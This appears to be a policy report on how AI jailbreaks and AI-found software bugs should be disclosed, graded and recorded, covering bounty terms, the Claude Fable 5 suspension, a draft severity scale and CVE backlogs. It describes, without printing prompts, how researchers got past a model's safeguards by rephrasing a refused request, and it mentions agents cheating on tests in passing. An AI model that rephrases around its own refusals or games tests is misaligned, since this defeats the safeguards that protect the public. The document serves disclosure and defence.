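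The GitLab record lists a "fixed" version, but a record of this jailbreak would therefore also need success rates for each model, the number of attempts behind them, and a way to repeat the test. A security team couldn't do much with that record, which supports NVIDIA's objection to putting it in the CVE list.

Developers and outsiders could use it even without a complete fix, though. The second and third companies could confirm that they were looking at the same attack as the first, and all three could check whether a later release had made it work again. Outsiders could find out which companies had responded.

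A bigger problem, as with CVE IDs, is deciding which flaws should share a number. One researcher combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. ("Universal" means they work for many kinds of harmful request, not on every model.) Giving each its own number would produce a list too long to be useful, so a number would have to stand for a technique rather than a particular prompt.

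FLARE-AI doesn't yet do this. Its sample report has an identifier for that report alone, so two people who reported the same jailbreak would get two identifiers. Security researchers warned during the consultation that slightly reworded prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that recognizes near-duplicates. Such software would help, but an expert would still have to match prompts that exploit the same weakness in different words.

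The best compromise is probably a separate list of jailbreak techniques, kept by a coordinator such as CERT/CC or in a database such as AVID. It would give developers a common reference without cluttering the CVE list. Nobody has published the facts needed to judge whether the list would be worth the work of maintaining it.

FLARE-AI could supply some of them. Longpre and colleagues already plan to study its effect on how many people report flaws and how well recipients respond. For jailbreaks, the most useful figure would be how often a report sent to several developers leads at least two of them to change something and then measure a lower success rate for the jailbreak. Shared reporting works if that happens often, but the extra copies are useless if most recipients already knew about the flaw or do nothing.

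CERT/CC could test whether a common number helps beyond forwarding the report by assigning one to each of a random half of the jailbreaks that affect several developers. It could then compare how quickly developers respond in each half and how often they investigate the same jailbreak twice.

SAFE could show how often the same failure occurs at different companies. If agents at five members cheat on tests in the same way, a shared name for the problem would let those companies compare remedies, even if none works completely. A common catalogue would be of little use if nearly every incident has a local cause, such as one company's badly configured server. Because the reports SAFE receives would be confidential, outsiders could tell which is the case only if the alliance published the counts.

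## Who should judge jailbreak reports and decide when they are published

Before a jailbreak can go on a shared list, someone has to decide how serious it is and when, if ever, to publish it. At present, the company whose model failed usually makes these decisions.

Developers have good reasons to want to keep making these decisions. Only they can change the model's safeguards, and they can search their own records for signs that someone has already used the method. Anthropic keeps Claude Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A developer can also keep a dangerous method secret. If a prompt gets a model to help build a chemical weapon, every extra organization with a copy could leak it.

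Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS Research and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, two AI safety nonprofits, argued in AI Frontiers in August 2026 for an independent coordinator, because a developer has something to lose by grading a report honestly. Companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testers, and a written record of a serious flaw might help somebody sue them for negligence. A coordinator has neither of these interests, and it can alert every company whose model has the same weakness.

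Suppliers and outside coordinators can both have a role. In ordinary software, the supplier judges a report first and writes the fix, but a dissatisfied finder can go to CERT/CC, and the embargo eventually ends even if the supplier objects. The dispute is over whether people who find jailbreaks should have the same recourse.

### What five developers accept

The table shows what the developers offered as of August 2026. The entries for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an NDA is a non-disclosure agreement.

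| Channel | Who can report what | Payment | Confidentiality | May the finder tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN program | Accepted applicants; universal jailbreaks | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | NDA, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber channel | Anyone; cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | No NDA; finder and Anthropic agree on timing | Yes |
| OpenAI, biology program | Accepted applicants; universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | NDA | Unclear |
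| Google | Anyone; feedback buttons in the product | None | No program terms | No program terms |
| Meta | Jailbreaks out of scope | None | No program terms | No program terms |
| SpaceXAI | Anyone; an email address, outside its bounty | None | No program terms | No program terms |

A bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that pay for jailbreaks, exclude them from their main bounty programs. Anthropic directs researchers to report jailbreaks by email instead of through its security bounty. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March. It covers attacks that hijack a user's agent at least half the time, but jailbreaks go to private programs. To win the full reward in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a researcher had to find one prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions in a new chat without setting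 off its moderation. OpenAI doubled the $25,000 reward in July.

Google says a bounty is the wrong tool because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google may well be right that blocking known examples doesn't remove the underlying weakness. That is a reason not to promise a quick fix, but it doesn't explain why finders have no proper place to send a report. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons, they found no way to describe a method and got no acknowledgement.

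An email address for reports doesn't help much if nobody answers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Researchers in the paid programs may not be allowed to warn a competitor when a jailbreak also works on its model. Anthropic's CBRN terms forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 terms put all prompts, outputs, findings and communications under the NDA. The companies could pass on the warning themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

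Anthropic is more open about vulnerabilities it finds in other companies' software, generally publishing the full technical details 30 days after a patch is available. It could fairly argue that software users need those details, while nobody needs instructions for misusing a model. That justifies keeping the jailbreak prompt secret, but not withholding the fact that the jailbreak existed or how long the company took to fix it.

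### Legal protection for people who test models

Trying to get dangerous answers out of a model usually breaks the developer's usage policy. Security programs often include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not cover jailbreaks if the program excludes jailbreaks.

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks researchers to wait for written notice before they disclose a vulnerability, but it supports their right to publish and leaves them free to report similar flaws to other companies. It offers worse terms to people who find CBRN jailbreaks, so a researcher's terms can depend heavily on which flaws a policy covers. Developers could extend a safe harbor to anyone who reports a jailbreak privately and doesn't misuse it, whether or not they pay for the report.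 This would be a small burden on developers, and it would help researchers without an employer's lawyers behind them, who have the most to fear.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic opened its cyber channel after a dispute with the US government over a single jailbreak. On 9 June 2026 it had released two versions of one model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defensive security work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous requests.

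Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around those safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, read their report at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. It refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when they rephrased the request. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

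Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports the call from Amazon's chief executive. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Anthropic source on the 90-minute demand.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive reportedly raises the problem with senior officials |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, by the source's account |
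| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control order covering both models |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

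The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, a White House adviser. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. The order cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

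Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the same exploit demonstration. It also argued that recalling models over flaws like this would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have similar flaws.

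Anthropic has the stronger technical argument because its tests address what an attacker gains, which is the right question, and Sacks's argument doesn't. Moussouris reached a similar conclusion and said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026).

But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from an expert it chose. Anthropic's statement of 12 June also described the jailbreak as finding a few known, minor vulnerabilities and didn't mention the exploit code. Even if the code turned out to be unremarkable, critics expect this kind of omission when a company assesses its own flaws.

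The government's evidence is harder to assess because outsiders haven't seen its evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing center, as the place that does such work, and said the order had not needed review by other departments.

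The repair shows why the developer has to be involved. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the controls ended 18 days after they began. A fix was therefore possible, contrary to what Moussouris had suggested, but it had the drawback she predicted, because the classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

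### A government coordinator

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes that the US government prepare for future cases by having CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, grade it and authorize publication. The response would depend on the grade and could range from a patch to cutting off public access.

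Trying the jailbreak on other models is the best part of the plan because it would have tested Anthropic's main claim without relying on Anthropic. CNAS would also grade how long a jailbreak lasts, since one that works for only one question is less useful to an attacker than one that keeps working throughout an agent's long task.

But a government agency has its own interests. The administration had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic was fighting that label in court. Sacks denied any connection between this and the export controls, but a developer in that position would not see the government as neutral. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it might prefer to keep some jailbreaks for itself.

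### Anthropic's severity scale

Much of the June argument was about the word "serious", which had no agreed meaning for jailbreaks. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
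| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a big speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many different attacks or targets it works for | One vulnerability | Many kinds of task |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the method into a real attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
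| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The result is one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. The scoring works as follows:

1. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.
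2. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level.
3. The assessor may raise that level but not lower it. Reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other unfixed jailbreaks.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high because it would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of systems. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the score is zero because every scanner already detects it.

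Under this rule the Amazon jailbreak would probably be a CJS-0. Anthropic found in its tests that other models could do everything in the report, and if that is right, scoring stops at the first axis. The rule is sensible, but it follows the same argument that Anthropic had just been making in its own defence. The score depends mostly on who chooses the other models and runs the comparison.

If a severity scale compares jailbreaks with existing tools, one company's release of a powerful model with weak safeguards lowers the severity of jailbreaks of everyone else's models, since attackers could use that model instead. The scale accurately measures the extra harm from each jailbreak, but it would be a bad measure of whether safeguards across the industry are good enough.

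Discoverability scores also need care, because a jailbreak gets the lowest score if a trusted finder keeps it confidential. An NDA can therefore reduce the official severity of the flaw it covers. Secrecy reduces the immediate danger, but if one researcher found the method in an afternoon, someone else probably will too. The draft is right to give the highest score to methods so easy to find that they are effectively public.

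### Who should own the scale

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. It calls the four axes a reasonable start but objects that they leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters far more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS has a similar gap, and CISA has stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS scores.

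The objection is correct, but a developer can't know every customer's setup. The scale could still help the developer decide what to fix first, while each customer works out its own exposure. Resilient Cyber doubts that most customers would do that work, because most never did it with CVSS.

Resilient Cyber also objects that developers whose models are under assessment wrote the scale, so outsiders may not trust it. It would rather see the scale move to OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or CoSAI. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, and the newsletter's author is one of its founding members.

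Moving the scale to a standards body would make the rules more public and give outsiders a vote, but it would help less than it seems. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the founders of CoSAI, and they also have people among the founding members of OWASP's scoring project. Somebody would also still have to apply the rules to each report, and a company doing so could understate a flaw on any scale.

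Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed the draft in August and urged other developers to join the work. The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, and they want similar scales for other catastrophic risks.

### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes that developers could make at once. NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also inform governments and any other developer whose model is affected. Companies would publish their grading rules, accept reports all year, and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval and would have to include such cases in published statistics.

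In the longer term they want a clearinghouse, an independent organization that would handle a report from start to finish:

1. It checks the researcher's identity and takes in the report.
2. It grades the report by rules that all the leading developers helped to write, and asks outside specialists to confirm any model outputs that seem to meet them.
3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and starts an embargo.
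4. After the embargo, it helps the researcher publish, pays a reward from a fund to which the developers contribute, and adds the case to public figures on severity and time to fix.

FLARE-AI already handles part of the intake by sending reports to CERT/CC. CERT/CC has also published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models with almost the same wording. Neither grades reports or pays rewards.

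Both authors have a stake in the outcome. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks, and Gleave's organization tests models for developers and governments, a service a clearinghouse might also need. Their experience is also the best evidence they offer. Gleave has personal contacts at the major developers, yet reports that the developers dispute how severe the jailbreaks are, set their own deadlines and don't promise to act. The developers' account of those cases would be useful, but the NDAs make it unlikely that we will hear it.

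Funding could also compromise the clearinghouse. If developers pay for it, a company that dislikes its grades can threaten to leave. Long-term contributions that don't depend on individual decisions would reduce this risk, and so would some public funding.

### Methods that remain dangerous after a fix

Defenders of strict NDAs can reply that some methods are never safe to publish. A fix may stop most attempts but not all, and a small change to the prompt's wording may get around it. The method may also work on downloadable models, and nobody can update the copies people already have. With biological or chemical weapons, one success could cause a disaster.

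A clearinghouse would also have to deal with companies that fix jailbreaks at different speeds. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models, and they take 5, 12, 30 and 80 days to fix it. If the clearinghouse publishes after 45 days, as CERT/CC normally does, the slowest company's model is exposed for another 35 days. If it waits for everyone, the slowest company decides the date, and a company that never fixes the problem can keep the finding secret forever.

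Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly avoid this problem because they would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but even a general description can give an expert a useful hint. The best rule is probably to separate the facts of a case from the method. The clearinghouse could publish, on a set date, how severe the jailbreak was, which models it affected and which companies had fixed it. It could then decide case by case whether to describe the method, and for weapons it would often be right never to do so.

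Total silence has risks too. Researchers who can't get an answer sometimes publish everything to force a fix, and some jailbreakers prefer posting on X to signing an NDA. A dependable private reporting channel would probably keep more of the dangerous methods out of public view than a strict NDA that many of the best researchers refuse to sign.

### What would settle the dispute

Developers could show whether they grade fairly by letting outsiders regrade old reports. Each company could supply 100 closed cases without its own grades, and two independent experts could grade each one. The differences between the experts' grades would show how much variation is normal. If the company's grades were consistently lower than theirs by more than that, it would be playing findings down. If not, the main argument for taking the grading away from developers would be much weaker. The experts could work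 under an NDA and publish only the totals.

Publishing how long fixes take would show whether developers are quick. The Fable 5 case is a poor guide because Anthropic had a strong reason to hurry while its new model was offline. A better figure would be the typical time to fix a problem reported by an unknown researcher, broken down by severity and including reports that the company never answered. With enough cases, one could also compare fix times for reports sent only to the developer and similar reports sent through a coordinator.

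A developer could test how dangerous publication is by asking two groups of vetted testers to rediscover patched jailbreaks on the old version of the model. Only one group would get the general descriptions that Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow. If that group were much faster, there would be a good case for keeping even the descriptions secret. Developers would have little reason to forbid publishing the descriptions if both groups took about as long.

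## Whether the CVE system can handle vulnerabilities found by AI

People who find bugs in AI software have an established place to report them, unlike people who find jailbreaks. Bugs in Keras, NVIDIA's Triton server or Amazon's agent tools get CVE IDs like bugs in any other program. They also wait in the same queues, which are growing quickly because AI models now find bugs faster than maintainers can fix them. A company that runs a model server may therefore learn late about a vulnerability in it, or get a record with too little detail for its scanner to use.

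### The volume in 2026

The CVE Program added 48,171 records in 2025. It added another 18,247 by mid-April 2026, or 174 a day, according to a count by Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). That was 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025. For the whole of 2026, FIRST, an association of incident response teams, had forecast 50,000 records, and Gamblin forecast 70,135. At 174 a day, the total would be about 63,500, which is above FIRST's forecast but below Gamblin's.

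The number of serious vulnerabilities reported has probably increased. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, tracks the CVE records of 21 notable organizations. It found that these records included more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June as in any month before April, when Anthropic announced its bug-finding model Claude Mythos Preview. These organizations may not be typical, since large companies were among the first to get such models.

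Anthropic uses its models to look for bugs in open-source software. Outside security firms check the findings before anyone tells the maintainers, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
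|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and learned of about three patches a day. Many of the reports were recent, which explains only part of the gap. Even if all 629 patches were for vulnerabilities reported by 22 May, 967 of those vulnerabilities (61%) would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Anthropic probably misses some patches, as it acknowledged in May, according to an article reposted on longform.social. The same article reports that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

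Many more reports may follow. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, noted that Anthropic had 23,019 candidate findings, more than 21,000 of which it had not yet reported. Many won't prove to be real vulnerabilities when checked, because a candidate can be any crash or suspicion the model produced. But VulnCheck warns that attackers may find the real ones before Anthropic reports them.

### NIST's change to the National Vulnerability Database

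Many security teams rely on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where NIST lists CVE records and adds details to them, a process called enrichment. These details can include a severity score, the type of weakness, and a machine-readable list of affected products and versions. Scanners can compare that list with the software a company has installed.

Until 2026, NIST aimed to enrich every record. NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would prioritize certain groups of records because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear its backlog. At that rate it could enrich about two-thirds of 63,500 new records. NIST also stopped routinely giving its own severity score to vulnerabilities that already had one from a CNA.

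Under NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a CVE record gets priority if attackers are known to be exploiting the vulnerability, if the federal government uses the software, or if the software is "critical" under a 2021 executive order. The page doesn't mention AI frameworks, so they have to qualify under the same criteria as other software.

| Case | Does the record get priority? |
|---|---|
| CISA lists the vulnerability as exploited | Yes, normally within one business day |
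| A federal agency uses the framework | Yes |
| Companies use the framework in production, but neither case above applies | Only if NIST considers it critical |
| People use the framework only for research or testing | No, unless one of the first two cases applies |

A model server could reasonably count as critical software. NIST's definition includes software with direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources, and a model server typically takes requests over a network and runs them on GPUs. But Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists categories of critical software such as operating systems, web browsers and backup software, and none of the categories is for AI. A library can also qualify if software in one of these categories needs it to operate. NIST excludes software used solely for research or testing,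 which probably rules out many experimental AI tools.

So NIST has neither excluded AI frameworks nor given them priority as a group. Records for less prominent agent tools will probably have to wait for enrichment. Users can email NIST to request it, but NIST promises to do it only "as resources allow".

A record without enrichment can still be useful. GitLab's prompt injection record, for example, lists the affected version ranges. The change matters most when the CNA supplies little information. At a CVE Program forum in July, Red Hat's Aubrey Olandt described how inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers cause false alarms and force people to check records by hand. She recommended including package URLs, which are standard names for software packages, in bills of materials and searching for those. A company with a good ML-BOM could then find an affected AI framework without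 waiting for NIST.

The US government is working on the problem, but the experts who have commented aren't convinced. In September, CISA published a plan to improve CVE data. Critics complained that it didn't address software identifiers and that CISA hadn't released the baseline figures needed to measure progress (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). In August, NIST asked for advice on modernizing the NVD, and *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes in response. Experts said the promises of Gold Eagle, the government's coordination program, were overblown, but that it could help organizations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

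### A pilot for frontier AI companies

The CVE Program's own response is to let leading AI companies assign CVE IDs to bugs they find in other people's software. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* adds requirements to the ordinary CNA rules. If a company's model found a bug in a small open-source model server, the procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. A person validates the finding, and the company prepares evidence that others can reproduce.
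2. The company checks whether the supplier is a CNA or appears on the CVE Program's partner list under another CNA. If so, it may not assign the ID. It would have to take a Keras bug to Google, for example.
3. It reads the project's security policy. If the policy names a different CNA, the company must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
4. It contacts the maintainers and tells them that they can choose any CNA. It should include a proposed fix or another remedy where feasible, unless they have said they don't want proposed fixes.
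5. If no CNA has assigned an ID and published a record after 72 hours, the company can do so itself.

The 72-hour period is best read as a limit on who may assign the ID, not on how long maintainers have to fix the bug. The pilot also requires companies to follow a disclosure process for medium- and high-severity vulnerabilities and to avoid exposing users before a fix is ready. But the last step, read alone, would let a company publish a record three days after contacting two volunteers who were away for the weekend, so the CVE Program should state explicitly what the 72 hours cover.

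Under another rule, companies should not assign an ID to a bug that is exposed only in an installation the supplier doesn't support. This could cause trouble for AI tools. For example, the maker of a program for running models at home might tell people not to connect it to the internet, and thousands might do so anyway. A bug that strangers could exploit on those machines might then get no ID from the maker. The rule would keep many unimportant bugs off the list, but it should take account of how people use the product.

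The requirement to propose fixes is probably the most valuable part of the pilot, because maintainers are short of time. Chris Nims of Capital One told the July forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes discussed there needed no changes from a person. That is encouraging, although a bank knows its own systems much better than an outsider knows a volunteer's project. Ken Williams of Broadcom warned that AI can find a real vulnerability and still recommend a poor fix.

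Neither the pilot's rules nor the CVE Board's discussion of it on 19 August names a participating company. OpenAI already assigns CVE IDs for its own products, but that role is separate from the pilot. The Board confirmed that companies in the pilot must still follow existing CNA rules. It also planned a small group to review concerns including duplicate findings and who gets credit for them. As of December 2026, no results appear to be public. The pilot ends with a review after six months, which would fall in early 2027 if the pilot began around August.

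### Deadlines for bugs in other people's software

An AI company that reports a bug also has to decide when to publish it. Researchers typically give the supplier 90 days before publishing, according to Tech Brew, and Anthropic and Google follow this practice. The policy of Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters, also covers bugs found by Google's AI agent Big Sleep.

| Company | If there is no fix | If there is a fix |
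|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes after 90 days | Generally publishes full details about 45 days after the patch |
| Google | Publishes after 90 days | Publishes details 30 days after a patch that meets the deadline |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline by default | No fixed period by default |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to open-source software and to closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to test. It doesn't govern how Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing handle bugs they find themselves. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic originally required partners to keep their findings inside the program, but since May they have been able to share them with maintainers, regulators and the public if they follow responsible disclosure practices.

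OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers bugs in open-source and commercial software, including those OpenAI staff come across while using a product. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the company said it expected such disclosure to become necessary as AI got better at finding and patching bugs. It left its disclosure timelines open because it expected some of those bugs to take longer to fix.

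A fixed deadline works badly when many reports arrive at once. Suppose a volunteer receives nine valid reports on one day and needs two weeks to fix each. After 90 days the volunteer has fixed six, and the other three become public without a patch. OpenAI's approach avoids this, but it lets a supplier delay indefinitely while users remain unaware of the danger. Such delays are riskier than they used to be, because an attacker with a similar model may find the same bug.

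The 90-day deadline is still the better default, as long as companies extend it for maintainers who are making progress and send reports no faster than a project can handle them, starting with the most serious. Google's Project Zero also gives the public an early warning. Since July 2025, it has announced which product is affected and when the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a bug, without technical details. For a widely used AI framework, this would let companies prepare for an update.

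### The argument at the July forum

At the CVE Program's forum on 30 July, many respondents to a live survey said the system was under strain. Some said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before, and described backlogs and burnout. According to the CVE Program's summary of their comments, the main bottleneck is deciding which reports are real, new and important. Bad reports have also become harder to spot, because AI now writes them in the same polished style as good ones.

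Gamblin, by then at Empirical Security, argued against this alarm in a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". The CVE Program exists to name vulnerabilities, and its list is growing partly because more organizations are finding and reporting bugs that already existed. Only a small fraction of published vulnerabilities need urgent action. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence added that the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number that attackers use.

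Both sides are probably right, because they are discussing different problems. Gamblin and Hansen are discussing danger to users, while most of the complaints concern the workload of people who handle reports. Two hundred harmless reports can overwhelm a maintainer without making any user less safe. But the backlog becomes a danger to users if it means that a report of a serious bug in a model server goes unread for a month.

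The evidence on each side has gaps. The survey's organizers called it a beta test, and people struggling with AI-generated reports were more likely to attend. A minority of respondents had seen no meaningful change. Ben Edwards, also of Empirical Security, found signs of recent growth in the number of records individual CNAs publish, but warned against drawing conclusions from anecdotes. A finding becomes a CVE record only after people have reviewed it, so the published total may understate the number of reports waiting.

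Epoch's figures count only serious bugs, which suggests that the growth does not consist mainly of trivial ones. But severity ratings are less reliable than they look. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that AI-assisted reports can exaggerate severity, especially when someone just asks a model for a score. Models do better when they assess each part of the scoring system against defined criteria.

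### Measures that would settle it

The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit is a poor measure, though people often cite it. If attackers exploit 100 of 50,000 published vulnerabilities one year and 150 of 100,000 the next, the share falls from 0.2% to 0.15% even though the number exploited rises by half.

Two better measures are the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploit before users can get a fix and the typical time from report to fix for serious bugs. If both rise as reports increase, the overload is making people less safe. If the catalogue doubles and neither rises, Gamblin is right, and the problem is mainly staffing and tools. Anthropic could help answer this by publishing how long projects of different sizes take to fix the bugs it reports.

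Anyone could run a simpler test for AI software with public data. For the ten most widely used model-serving frameworks and agent tools, they could measure how many days passed before each CVE record named the affected product and versions in a form that scanners can read. Comparing records from before and after 15 April would show whether NIST's change has left users of AI software waiting longer for this information, or whether CNAs have supplied it in NIST's place.

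## Whether these norms should be voluntary or required by law

Most publishers who sign a model, list its datasets or answer a jailbreak report do so by choice. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that two US senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, urged the Trump administration in October 2026 to make federal AI safety standards and independent testing mandatory. Binding European Union rules already cover some of these norms but leave large gaps.

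### The case for keeping them voluntary

The formats are new, and a law written now could lock in the wrong one. OMS dates from June 2025, its maintainers still haven't settled how a signature should relate to a model's other records, and there is no agreement on which fields a bill of materials should contain. The UK government's code of practice on AI security, published in January 2025, five months before OMS, asks developers to publish hashes of their models so that others can check them. If Parliament had made the code compulsory at once, the law would have required a weaker method than signing, because an intruder at a hub can replace a hash along with the model.

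Lawmakers can partly avoid this by requiring a result instead of a format. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires a software bill of materials in "a commonly used and machine-readable format", which allows both CycloneDX and SPDX. But companies then have to guess what counts as compliance.

In the EU, harmonised standards are supposed to save companies from guessing how to comply, because authorities presume that a product built to one complies with the law. The standards are running late. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed giving the standards bodies two more months for the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) standards due that year, but left the law's dates unchanged, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back*. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, wants the law to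 wait for the standards, as it explains in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026). Waiting would be fairer to companies trying to comply, but it would also let a slow committee postpone the law, and companies with an interest in delay often have people on such committees.

A legal duty to document every file might also lead independent volunteers like bartowski to stop publishing the quantized copies that many users depend on.

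### The case for legal duties

Voluntary norms have achieved little so far. Few publishers are known to sign their models or to disclose enough for anyone to re-derive a quantized copy, and developers set their own terms for jailbreak reports. A developer who skips this work saves money, and customers can't easily tell.

A legal duty to sign models would do little by itself, because so few users verify signatures. Someone, such as the hub or the company that builds the model into a product, would also have to be responsible for checking them. Reporting duties have less of this problem, since one report can lead to a fix that protects people who have never heard of the flaw.

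The law can also protect companies that report problems, which the proposed SAFE exchange doesn't formally do. Under the CRA, reporting alone does not increase a company's liability. This also applies to voluntary reports, which can cover near misses and vulnerabilities nobody has exploited yet.

### The EU's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities

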